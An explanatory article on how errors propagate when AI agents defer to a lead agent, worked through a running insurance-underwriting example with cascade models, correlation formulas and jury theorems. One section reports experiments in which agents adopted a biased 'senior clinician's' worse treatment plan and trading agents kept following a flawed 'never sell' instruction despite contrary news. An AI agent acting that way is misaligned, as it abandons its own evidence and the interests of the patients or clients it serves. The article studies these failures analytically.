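# How errors propagate when many AI agents defer to one lead agent's judgment

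## What a lead agent and its followers are

A lead agent is an AI agent whose assessment of a case is shown to other agents, its followers, before they decide the case themselves. Sharing one thorough assessment saves work, but a mistake in it can affect every follower's decision. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a report by researchers from around the world, lists this among the risks of joining agents together: errors can "propagate, compound and amplify" as agents interact. People have long used similar arrangements. In the London insurance market, a lead underwriter sets the price and terms of a shared policy, and other insurers then join it.

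### Agents and the ways of joining them

The word "agent" has several overlapping definitions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition the programmer Simon Willison quotes with approval. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and a tool is anything it can call on, such as a web search or a database. In the loop, the model reads the material so far, chooses an action, receives the result and repeats until the task is done. Singapore AISI instead defines an agent by four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. An underwriting agent that fits either definition might open a broker's file on a warehouse, look up past floods on the street, compare the price with prices for similar buildings and return a verdict.

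*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the patterns in which developers connect agents by who can send messages to whom. They range from agents that never communicate, with a program collecting their outputs, to agents that all talk to one another.

A coordinator with workers lies between these. Anthropic's manual for its programming product, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, describes a "team lead" that assigns tasks and combines the results, and "teammates" that work separately and can message one another. Agents can also form a chain, each passing its output to the next. In a panel, all the members decide the same question, and the others may see one member's opinion before they answer.

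A lead agent can appear in any of these patterns. A coordinator may state its view of a case while handing out the work, and an early agent in a chain may settle a question that later ones were supposed to examine. An agent is the lead if the others see its assessment before making their own. An agent's title doesn't reliably show whether it has this role. When a Claude Code teammate submits a plan for approval, for instance, the software approves it immediately, without the team lead reviewing it.

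### Deference, obedience and coincidence

A follower defers when it adopts the lead's judgment in place of its own, regardless of its own evidence. That evidence, which economists call a private signal, is what the follower knows about the case apart from what others have said or done, such as a flood map that the lead never opened. A follower can give the lead's view some weight without deferring. For example, a follower that reads the lead's judgment of "price adequate", consults its flood map and concludes that the price is inadequate has judged for itself.

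Obedience concerns actions, while deference concerns beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls someone a theoretical authority if their judgment gives others a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does. A practical authority gives directives that are reasons to act. For example, a speed limit gives drivers a reason to slow down even if they think the road is safe.

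In AI systems, a single message can easily both give an order and offer a judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives a coordinating Claude the standing of an operator or user towards its subagents. Its messages to them count as instructions, while their replies count only as information. The order "record this price as adequate" and the judgment "this price is adequate" therefore reach a subagent through the same channel. A subagent that obeys without deferring can record the price as told and add that its own evidence points the other way, but one that defers accepts the judgment and reports no disagreement.

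Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, produced each behaviour in a separate experiment. To study deference, they built a chain of five agents that drew up a treatment plan for a patient. The second agent proposed the plan that clinical guidelines supported. The third, prompted to act as a biased senior clinician, proposed a worse one. When the researchers told the last two agents that this clinician was "highly experienced", the chain ended with the worse plan in 10 of 10 runs. Without those words, it did so in 0 of 10. No prompt told any agent to follow the clinician, and the version that included those words even noted that authorities may be wrong. Ten runs of one scenario are not enough to estimate how often agents would defer in other work, but they do show that a few words about an agent's status can be enough to make others defer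 to it.

To test obedience, Huang and colleagues gave a chain of trading agents a flawed standing instruction, such as never to sell, and then fed it market news that undercut the instruction. Only one run in 12 changed course early, although the agents' main goal was to protect the client's money. The instruction also distorted how the agents interpreted the facts, and the agent that analysed the market sometimes treated pessimistic news as neutral. Obedience and deference can therefore overlap in practice, even though they are separate in principle.

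Agents can also make the same errors without any contact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

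A later test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found still more overlap. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that were wrong voted together.

Followers often run on the same model as their lead, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes independently. In Claude Code, a teammate uses the lead's current model by default. When 20 followers share a lead's mistake, they may have copied it, or each may have made it independently. To find out which, one has to give the same followers the same case with the lead's view hidden.

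### Why deference is attractive

The plainest reason for agents to defer to a lead is cost. AI companies generally charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes, and 20 agents that each study a whole file use roughly 20 times the tokens of one. Anthropic warns that its agent teams use significantly more tokens than a single session. Discussion adds to the cost. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured a coordination overhead of 58% over a single agent for agents that worked apart, and 285% for agents under a coordinator. A follower that copies the lead saves money because it needs to read only one verdict, but it does so by skipping a second check of the file.

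Deference also makes sense when the lead is better at the task. It may run on a stronger model or have documents that the followers lack. A follower that is right 70% of the time will make fewer mistakes if it copies a lead that is right 80% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether the group gains too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that a shared judgment can be at least as accurate as separate ones, especially when it averages many separate estimates, so that every decision uses everyone's information. Much depends on what information the lead used. A lead that gathers the followers' flood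 maps and claims records before deciding pools their evidence, but if it decides from its own file alone, followers that copy it leave their own evidence unused.

Deferring to a lead also makes the agents' answers consistent. If 20 agents judge one building separately and each has a 70% chance of being right, they will typically split 14 to 6, and a broker who receives both answers will want to know why they differ. When all 20 copy the lead, the broker gets a single answer, though it may be wrong.

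### Twenty underwriting agents and their lead

Suppose 20 AI underwriting agents must each decide whether the price offered for insuring a building is high enough for the risk. A lead agent assesses the building first, and the 20 agents, its followers, see its verdict of "adequate" or "inadequate" before deciding. The lead judges 80% of buildings correctly, and each follower, working alone, judges 70% correctly.

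The followers do not see one another's decisions. If they did, and decided in turn, an information cascade could form, which is a run of decisions in which each agent acts the same way regardless of its own evidence. In the 13 experiments of *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), AI agents were generally more prone to this than people.

The percentages are probabilities, which can be read here as long-run shares. Over 1,000 buildings, the lead is wrong on about 200 and each follower, judging alone, is wrong on about 300. Two agents' errors are independent when knowing that one agent is wrong about a building doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong about it. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so the lead and a follower, judging separately, are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%, of buildings, and two followers are both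 wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%.

Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Two followers that are each wrong on 30% of buildings could at most be wrong together on 30%, which happens if they always fail on the same ones. The correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), places a pair between chance and complete overlap:

ρ = (share of buildings on which both are wrong − 0.09) / (0.30 − 0.09)

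If errors are independent, ρ is 0, and if the two always err together, ρ is 1. If both are wrong on 15% of buildings, ρ is 0.06 / 0.21, or about 0.29. The example assumes independent errors unless stated otherwise. The multiple-choice results suggest that this is optimistic for agents that run on similar models.

The deference rate, d, is the share of cases in which a follower copies the lead instead of judging for itself. Followers agree with the lead more often than they copy it, because a follower can reach the same verdict on its own. With only two possible verdicts, a follower that never copies (d = 0) still agrees with the lead whenever both are right (0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of buildings) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.3 = 6%), for a total of 62%. An operator whose logs show 60% agreement therefore has no evidence of copying.

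### Three meanings of error amplification

"Error amplification" can mean that agents are wrong more often, that more of them are wrong at once, or that their errors have larger consequences. Figures for these different meanings are easy to confuse. Kim, Gu and colleagues use the term for two measures in the same paper. One is the error rate of a multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent, which is about 1.1 to 1.3. The other uses the agents' logs to estimate how much extra computing work their coordination failures cause. It ranges from about 4 to 17, but a value of 17 doesn't mean the agents were wrong 17 times as often.

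The number of agents that fail at once can rise while each agent's own record stays the same. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that used language models to rank the same job applicants, with each firm picking its model at random and interviewing the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Had the firms' rankings been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.3%. Every firm turned away three quarters of the applicants in both situations. Only the overlap between their rejections differed. (A rejection is not necessarily an error, but the arithmetic of overlap is the same.)

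In the underwriting example, the three meanings diverge completely. The table compares followers that never copy with followers that always do. It assumes that each wrong decision costs £10,000, whichever way it is wrong. The last row adds £200,000 whenever all 20 are wrong about the same building, since one fire can then cause a loss for every agent that accepted too low a price.

| Measure | Every follower judges alone (d = 0) | Every follower copies the lead (d = 1) |
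|---|---|---|
| How often: share of decisions that are wrong | 30% | 20% |
| How many at once: share of buildings on which all 20 are wrong | about 1 in 29 billion | 1 in 5 |
| How costly: average loss per building | £60,000 | £40,000 |
| How costly, with the extra loss when all 20 are wrong | £60,000 | £80,000 |

When the lead judges a building correctly, copying prevents the six or so mistakes that the followers would have made on their own, but when the lead is wrong, copying raises the number of mistakes from about six to 20. The lead gets 20% of buildings wrong, so copying cuts the average number of mistakes per building by a third, from six to four. This still leaves the followers no more accurate than the lead.

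Copying the lead can cost less or more than having each follower judge alone. If every mistake costs the same, copying is cheaper because the followers make fewer mistakes. If there is an extra loss when the followers fail together, followers that copy incur it on one building in five, while followers that judge alone almost never do. The two arrangements cost the same when the extra loss is £100,000. Above that figure, copying costs more, even though the followers are wrong less often.

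## Working out when following a lead makes the group less accurate

A group can lose accuracy even when each follower becomes more accurate by copying a better lead, because a follower that copies no longer reveals its own evidence to the agents that decide later. Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on how accurate the followers would be without a lead, so the calculation starts with a group that has no lead.

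### How two matching verdicts start a cascade

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model. Agents take turns, in a fixed order, answering a question with two possible answers that are equally likely to be right. Each agent has its own evidence, which points to the right answer with probability p, and errors in different agents' evidence are independent. Each agent also sees all the earlier answers, but not the evidence behind them, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

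Suppose the 20 underwriting agents assess a building this way, with no lead and p at 0.70. The first agent has only its own evidence, so its verdict reveals that evidence exactly. Say the verdict is "adequate".

If the second agent's evidence also points to "adequate", it agrees. If its evidence points to "inadequate", the two pieces of evidence are equally strong, so both answers are equally likely. In the 1992 model, an agent in this position tosses a coin.

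Suppose the second verdict is also "adequate", but the third agent's evidence points to "inadequate". The third agent knows what evidence the first one had. The second agent probably had the same, but it may have had contrary evidence and tossed a coin. To compare the two answers, the third agent takes each in turn and multiplies the probabilities that, if that answer were correct, the first agent would say "adequate", the second would say it too, and its own evidence would point to "inadequate".

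If the price is adequate: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.1785

If the price is inadequate: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) × 0.7 = 0.1365

The probability that the price is adequate is therefore 0.1785 / (0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57%. The lecture notes in Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades* show that this probability is (p + 1)/3 for any p. The third agent does best to answer "adequate" even though its own evidence points the other way. It would have given the same answer if its evidence had agreed, so nobody can infer that evidence from its verdict.

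The fourth agent is then in the same position as the third, so it also answers "adequate" whatever its evidence, and so does every agent after it. The twentieth agent sees 19 verdicts of "adequate", which contain no more information than the first two.

If the first two verdicts differ, which happens 21% of the time at p = 0.70, they cancel out and the third agent decides as if it were the first. The chance that ten agents answer without starting a cascade is 0.21^5, or about 1 in 2,400. The outcome also depends on the order of the evidence. If the first two agents have evidence for "adequate" and the next two have evidence against, everyone can end up answering "adequate", while the same four pieces of evidence in reverse order can lead everyone to answer "inadequate".

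Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, arrived at the same idea independently. In his example, 100 people choose between neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence for B, but the one whose evidence favours A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels the first person's, which leaves only the 51% chance, so the second person also picks A. Everyone else does the same, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own evidence, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Each person reasons correctly and makes the best choice available to them, but the second person's choice harms those who come later. Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality".

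### How often a cascade is right

At p = 0.70, the first two verdicts are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise the process starts again with the same odds. The long-run chance that the cascade is right is therefore 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 0.753. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch give the general formula:

Chance of a correct cascade = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

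Seeing one another's verdicts raises the agents' accuracy from 70% to about 75%, no matter how many agents there are. The average over the first 20 agents is slightly lower, at 74.6%, because the first two do no better than they would alone.

The coin toss matters more than it might seem to. An agent whose evidence conflicts with the only verdict that counts has an even chance of being right whichever way it answers. It loses nothing by reporting its own evidence, but the agents after it gain, because two matching verdicts then always reflect two matching pieces of evidence. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, give a formula that covers both rules. If a tied agent goes with its own evidence with probability β (the Greek letter beta), then:

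Chance of a correct cascade = p(1 − β(1 − p)) / (1 − 2βp(1 − p))

With a fair coin, β is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.753 again. If tied agents always report their own evidence, β is 1 and the chance rises to 0.845. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, have tied agents follow their own evidence and note that the 1992 model doesn't. Because published models differ, anyone who quotes a figure for how often cascades are right should check which rule it is based on. Telling AI agents to report their own evidence when tied takes only a line in the prompt, provided they can recognise a tie.

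### What happens when a better-informed agent goes first

In economics, a "fashion leader" is an agent whose evidence others regard as more accurate than their own. Suppose a lead that is right 71% of the time gives its verdict before the followers, which are each right 70% of the time. If the first follower's evidence contradicts the lead, the probability that the lead is right and the follower's evidence is wrong is 0.71 × 0.3 = 0.213, compared with 0.29 × 0.7 = 0.203 for the reverse. The lead's answer is therefore more likely, by 51% to 49%, so the follower copies it. The second follower learns nothing from that copy, so it faces the same comparison and copies the lead too. The group is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75.3% without the lead.

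Each follower is one percentage point more accurate than it would be judging alone, but the group is about four points less accurate than if it decided in turn without a lead. The group would do better with a slightly less accurate lead. If the lead were right only 69% of the time, the first follower would trust its own evidence whenever the two conflicted, so both verdicts would be informative. Across all possible sequences, later followers would then have a long-run accuracy of about 80.4%. Raising the lead's accuracy from 69% to 71% therefore lowers later followers' accuracy by more than nine points. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved more generally in 1992 that when the followers are all equally accurate, everyone from the third agent onwards is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than they are, rather than slightly more.

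A shared document can do the same damage as a lead. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 30 years of this research, points out that if everyone receives a public report slightly more accurate than their own evidence, even the first agent to decide will ignore its own evidence. A market bulletin sent to all 20 underwriting agents could therefore start a cascade before any of them gives a verdict.

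The lead in the running example has a much bigger advantage because it is right 80% of the time. A follower with contrary evidence compares 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 with 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and finds that the lead's answer is 63% likely to be right. All 20 followers therefore copy the lead's answer and are right 80% of the time. This is better than the 75.3% for a leaderless group that breaks ties with a coin toss, but it leaves the followers' evidence unused. Combining the evidence of all 20 followers, without the lead's, would give the right answer about 97% of the time.

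The group can use some of that evidence if the lead waits and gives its verdict second, after one follower. The lead relies on its own stronger evidence, so the next agent sees two independent verdicts. If they agree, a cascade starts. If they disagree, the lead is still more likely to be right, but the probability is only 63%. The third agent's own evidence is 70% accurate, so it follows that evidence, and its verdict is informative as well. The long-run accuracy is about 86%, six points higher than when the same lead goes first. Courts have long used a similar order. According to the Talmud, as cited in the 2021 survey, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority. Some modern courts, including those of the US Navy, have similar rules.

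### Where the break-even lies

When every follower copies the lead, the group is exactly as accurate as the lead. The lead's break-even accuracy is therefore the accuracy the followers would reach by deciding in turn without a lead. A lead that is more accurate than each follower but below the break-even makes the group less accurate, because the followers have good reason to copy it. The table gives the break-even for each of the two ways of settling ties.

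| Accuracy of each follower alone | Break-even if tied followers toss a coin | Break-even if tied followers report their own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.692 |
| 0.70 | 0.753 | 0.845 |
| 0.80 | 0.857 | 0.941 |
| 0.90 | 0.940 | 0.988 |

In the running example, whether the lead makes the group more accurate depends on how followers break ties. A lead that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than a leaderless group whose tied members toss coins, but less accurate than one whose tied members report their own evidence. The lead and the leaderless group are equally accurate when tied followers go with their own evidence about 79% of the time. In experiments by Goeree and colleagues, people in this position did so 85% of the time. Followers that behaved like them would reach 81.1% accuracy without a lead, so adding the lead would make them slightly less accurate.

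These break-evens apply only to followers that can see one another's verdicts. In the basic version of the example they can't, so without a lead each follower would stay at 70% accuracy, and any lead that is more than 70% accurate raises the share of correct decisions. The same lead can therefore help one group and harm an equally skilled one, depending on what the followers would have learned from one another without it.

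Correlated errors among followers also strengthen the case for following the lead. If two followers report their own evidence and their errors are independent, they are right 0.49 / 0.58 = 84.5% of the time when they agree. If they are both wrong on 15% of buildings instead of 9%, as in the earlier example with a correlation of about 0.29, they are both right on 55%. When they agree, they are then right only 0.55 / 0.70 = 78.6% of the time, which is less often than the lead alone. Followers that run on the same model learn less from one another's verdicts, so the group loses less by following a good lead instead of exchanging them.

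### When cascades fail to form

Cascades depend on agents giving coarse verdicts, such as yes or no. If they report probabilities instead, others can infer their evidence. Suppose the lead reports an 80% chance that the price is adequate. A follower whose evidence agrees will arrive at 90%, and one whose evidence conflicts will arrive at 63%. Both would give the same yes-or-no verdict, "adequate", but anyone who sees their probabilities can work out which evidence each had.

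Reports don't have to be exact to achieve this, although a badly chosen scale can make matters worse. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues examine agents that choose from evenly spaced options and are penalized by the square of the distance between their choice and the truth, so each agent picks the option closest to its own estimate. With three options (0%, 50% and 100%), agents that are right 70% of the time all do best to answer 50% whatever their evidence, so nobody learns anything from the others' answers. With five options, the first agent answers 25% or 75%, which reveals its evidence. A cascade then starts only once one side is four pieces of evidence ahead, and by that point that side is right about 97% of the time. If the lead, which is right 80% of the time, goes first and everyone uses the five-point scale, the group is still right about 95% of the time. Finer scales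 help less when the evidence is weak. For agents that are right only 51% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues found no improvement from 3 options to 49.

Agents can also share the evidence itself. If the first underwriting agent attaches its flood map, every later agent can use the map, even if one of them ignores it. Evidence then keeps accumulating after the verdicts have settled, and a long enough run of contrary evidence will change them. In the model, a large enough group that shares its evidence becomes almost certain to find the right answer. If agents see only yes-or-no verdicts and break ties with a coin flip, they get less than half of the improvement that sharing evidence could bring, however good their evidence is.

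Hiding some of the verdicts has a similar effect. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (Wan, Xia and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that are right two thirds of the time and break ties by reporting their own evidence. On average, a third are wrong if they see no other verdicts, and a fifth are wrong if they see all earlier ones. If each agent sees a random selection of the right size, the share that is wrong shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The early agents mostly see one verdict or none, so they report their own evidence, which gives later agents many independent verdicts. The result is about very large groups, and the best selection depends on the group's size, so it can't be used directly to choose a selection for 20 followers.

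A follower with strong enough evidence will go against any cascade. Suppose one underwriting agent finds a surveyor's report that is right 95% of the time and contradicts the lead. The odds are 19 to 1 for the report and 4 to 1 for the lead, so the report is about 83% likely to be right, and the follower should disagree. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied what happens when the strength of evidence varies. According to the 2021 survey, they found that the group is sure to reach the right answer eventually only if there is no upper limit to how strong an agent's evidence can be. Without such a limit, agreement always carries a little information, because an agent that agrees has not found evidence strong enough to make it disagree.

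This result offers limited reassurance in practice because it concerns an endless line of agents, and learning can be so slow that a group of 20 would benefit little. It also assumes that agents can look for evidence without using any resources. If looking takes even a few resources, according to the survey, agents eventually stop and learning ends, however strong the evidence might have been. A follower told to save tokens may never open the surveyor's report. And if the agents have different aims, Smith and Sørensen found, the group can settle into a state where verdicts stay split forever and no one can find a decisive reason in the record to choose either side.

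### Why cascades are easy to break, and when they are not

A cascade rests on very little evidence, so a little contrary evidence can end it. When each agent's own evidence is right 70% of the time (p = 0.70), a leaderless cascade has a 75.3% probability of being right, whether two agents or 2,000 have joined it. If everyone then sees one new piece of contrary evidence, as reliable as a single agent's own, that probability drops to about 57%. This is too low to outweigh an agent's own evidence, so the next agent follows its own evidence and the group starts learning again. Any contrary public evidence that is right more than 57% of the time would have the same effect.

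Occasional public information can make the group much more accurate. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the outcome for a line of 1,000 agents that are each right 75% of the time on their own. With no public information, the line ends in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one piece of equally reliable evidence becomes public over the whole line, and to 98% with an average of ten.

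The more accurate the lead, the more contrary evidence it takes to stop followers from copying it. If the lead is right 80% of the time, one public piece of contrary evidence that is right 70% of the time is still enough to make followers use their own evidence. If the lead is right more than 84.5% of the time, followers keep copying it despite that evidence. A correction that would work with a weaker lead can therefore fail to stop followers from copying a good lead's mistake.

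Fragility also depends on the followers knowing which verdicts are copies. A follower that mistakes each copy for a separate judgment, an error that the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin have modelled, becomes more confident with every agent that joins. Suppose it sees the lead's verdict and five copies. The probability that the lead is right is still 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the follower counts each copy as fresh evidence with odds of 7 to 3, it calculates odds of about 277 to 1, or 99.6%. The surveyor's report, with its odds of 19 to 1, should outweigh the lead's verdict no matter how many agents have copied it. This follower would side with the lead after seeing only two copies, because 4 × 7/3 × 7/3 is about 22.

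Even with graded reports, followers overcount the lead's evidence if they treat the reports they receive as independent. The first follower's estimate already includes that evidence, so a second follower that combines it with the lead's report counts the evidence twice. If all the followers reason this way, the third counts it four times and the tenth 512 times. Before relying on graded reports, an operator needs to make sure that followers either know which reports each agent had seen or receive estimates that exclude the lead's view.

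### What people did in the urn experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. An urn held three marbles, either two red and one blue or two blue and one red. One at a time, players drew a marble, looked at it privately, put it back and announced which urn they thought it was. Each draw therefore pointed to the correct urn two thirds of the time. If players whose evidence is evenly split go with their own draw, the theory predicts a wrong cascade in one group out of five.

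Cascades formed less reliably than the theory predicts. Goeree and colleagues reanalysed 45 of the experiment's sequences, each with six players. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of them, whereas the theory predicts about 99% if players toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. In 27%, at least one cascade formed and then broke. Players whose marble contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, while those whose marble agreed with it did so only about 5% of the time.

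Six players are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues ran longer versions with 20 or 40 students. The students earned $1.00 for each right answer and $0.10 for each wrong one. Each student's evidence was right five ninths of the time in some sessions and two thirds of the time in others. Cascades formed in all 322 sequences, but the first one lasted to the end in only 25, and most sequences went through several.

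The breaks helped the groups find the right answer. Of the players who broke a cascade, 84% had drawn contrary evidence, so the others could learn from a break. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21% of the time, whereas a right cascade that broke was followed by a wrong one less than 6% of the time. The last cascade in a sequence was also more likely to be right than the first. According to the theory, the players who broke cascades were making mistakes, because the verdicts they could see should have outweighed a single marble. Agents that always calculated correctly would never have broken a cascade, so a group of them that started a wrong one would have stayed wrong to the end.

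## Calculating how many followers fail together

AI followers probably copy a lead only some of the time, so the useful calculation covers those cases. It again uses the basic version of the example, in which the 20 followers see the lead's verdict but not one another's.

### The copying model

On each building, every follower copies the lead with probability d and otherwise judges alone. The lead is right with probability q, and a follower judging alone is right with probability p. For now, we assume that each follower decides separately whether to copy, and that the errors followers make when judging alone are independent of one another and of the lead's errors.

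A follower is wrong if it copies a wrong verdict or if it judges alone and makes its own mistake. Its error rate is therefore:

e = d(1 − q) + (1 − d)(1 − p)

If followers copy the lead on 80% of buildings, then e = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.22. Each follower is wrong 22% of the time, compared with 30% if it never copies.

An error rate of 22% means that an average of 4.4 of the 20 followers are wrong per building, but exactly four or five are wrong on only about 2% of buildings. When the lead is wrong, each follower is wrong with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, so about 17 of the 20 are wrong. When the lead is right, that probability is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so about one is wrong.

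Two followers are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.86² + 0.8 × 0.06² = 15.1% of buildings. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.22², or 4.8%. The difference, about 0.102, is the covariance of their errors, and it always equals d²q(1 − q). Dividing it by e(1 − e) gives the correlation, as before:

ρ = d²q(1 − q) / (e(1 − e))

In the example, the correlation is 0.1024 / 0.1716, or about 0.60. Karge (2026) derives the same formula in *Bridging Dependence* and points out that it reduces to ρ = d² when the lead and the followers are equally accurate, which is useful as a first estimate. For example, followers that copy an equally accurate lead half the time have errors with a correlation of 0.25.

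### How many independent followers the group is worth

The correlation determines how much the number of wrong followers varies from building to building. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For N followers:

Variance of the number wrong = N × e(1 − e) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The first part, N × e(1 − e), is the variance for independent followers. The bracket accounts for correlation between followers. Each follower can be paired with N − 1 others, and each pairing adds ρ. Survey statisticians, who meet the same problem when they interview several people from one household, call the bracket the design effect. In the example it is 1 + 19 × 0.60, or about 12.3. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 6.5 wrong followers per building, compared with 1.9 if the followers were independent.

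Dividing N by the bracket gives the effective number of followers:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For the 20 followers, the effective number is 20 / 12.3, or about 1.6. The share of them that is wrong varies as much as it would among 1.6 independent followers with the same error rate. Adding followers barely reduces this variation, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

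The table shows how the example changes as the deference rate rises. The last column assumes that a coin toss settles a 10–10 vote.

| Deference rate d | Each follower wrong | Correlation ρ | Effective number of followers | At least 15 of 20 wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 20 | 0.004% | 96.7% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 0.03 | 12.5 | 0.1% | 93.5% |
| 0.4 | 26% | 0.13 | 5.7 | 1.8% | 84.7% |
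| 0.6 | 24% | 0.32 | 2.9 | 9.9% | 80.4% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 0.60 | 1.6 | 19% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 1 | 20% | 80.0% |

Increasing d from 0 to 0.8 cuts the average error by about a quarter, but it also raises the chance that at least 15 followers are wrong about the same building from about 1 in 23,000 to nearly 1 in 5. At d = 0.4, the majority vote has already lost 12 of the nearly 17 percentage points of accuracy it can lose, even though the correlation is only 0.13.

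### Jury theorems with an opinion leader

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and are each right more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches certainty. This result, the jury theorem, is the usual justification for asking many agents the same question. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) extended the analysis to voters who influence one another or share an influence. In the version that later work took up, an opinion leader doesn't vote, but each voter follows the leader's opinion with a fixed probability. This is the copying model with a leader exactly as accurate as the voters. Kai Spiekermann and Robert Goodin later allowed the leader to be better or worse than the voters, and found the level of influence at which Condorcet's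 guarantee fails.

The threshold is easy to work out for two possible verdicts. When the lead is wrong, a follower gets the right answer only by judging alone and judging well, which happens with probability (1 − d)p. A large group will outvote a wrong lead only if this is more than one half, so the condition is:

d < 1 − 1/(2p)

For followers that are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 29%. Below that deference rate, adding followers pushes the majority's accuracy towards 100%. Above it, the majority of a large group repeats the lead's answer, so its accuracy stays at the lead's 80% however many followers vote. The limit doesn't depend on the lead's accuracy, so a better lead doesn't make a higher deference rate safer in this respect. At the limit, the correlation between two followers' errors is only about 0.07, which an operator could easily dismiss as harmless.

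The guarantee below the limit applies to very large groups. Karge gives a formula for the lowest possible accuracy of a group of any size, but for 20 followers at d = 0.2 it gives only 54%, while the direct calculation in the table gives 93.5%. For a group this small, calculating the accuracy directly is better than relying on the theorem.

### When joint failure matters

If mistakes are small and correctable, and their costs add up, only the average error matters. At £10,000 per wrong decision, raising d from 0 to 0.8 lowers the average loss per building from £60,000 to £44,000. With d at 0.8, the total loss over 1,000 buildings is about £44 million, give or take £2 million. The followers still fail in clusters, but an operator who can wait for the clusters to average out should prefer copying.

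The averaging works only if the lead's mistakes on different buildings are unrelated. A lead that misreads a flood map will be wrong about a whole district, and the 1,000 buildings then average out only as well as a much smaller number of independent cases would.

Joint failure matters most where an operator can't wait for losses to average out. If a loss of £150,000 on one building would exhaust the operator's reserves, copying at d = 0.8 raises the chance of that happening from remote to nearly one building in five. Followers that each hold part of the same risk, such as insurers on a shared policy, can't wait for losses to average out either. Joint failure is also a problem when actions can't be undone, such as deleting records or paying out money. When errors are scattered, some followers nearly always disagree, which gives someone a reason to stop. Disagreement is easier to dismiss when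 17 of 20 followers make the same mistake, because the other three appear to be wrong.

The same calculation shows that deference weakens a majority vote used to confirm the lead's verdict. Suppose the operator accepts the verdict if at least 15 of the 20 followers agree with it. If the followers judge independently, they reach this level of agreement on only a third of buildings, but the lead is right on 99.997% of those. At d = 0.8, they reach it on 99% of buildings, and the lead is right on 81% of those. The lead is right on 80% of all buildings, so the vote adds only one percentage point.

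### What a single deference rate leaves out

In the model, each follower decides separately whether to copy. In practice they may all copy on the same cases, for example whenever a file is long or the lead sounds certain. Suppose all 20 copy on the same 80% of buildings and judge alone on the rest. Each follower still has an error rate of 22%, but the correlation rises from 0.60 to 0.76. All 20 are now wrong on 16% of buildings, compared with about 1% when they decide separately.

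Followers may also copy the lead less often when it is wrong, because a wrong verdict is more likely to conflict with what they can see. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for this when predicting which agents in a team have made mistakes. It estimates the effect of messages separately for right and wrong senders, since a receiving agent may adopt an error, correct it or override a correct answer.

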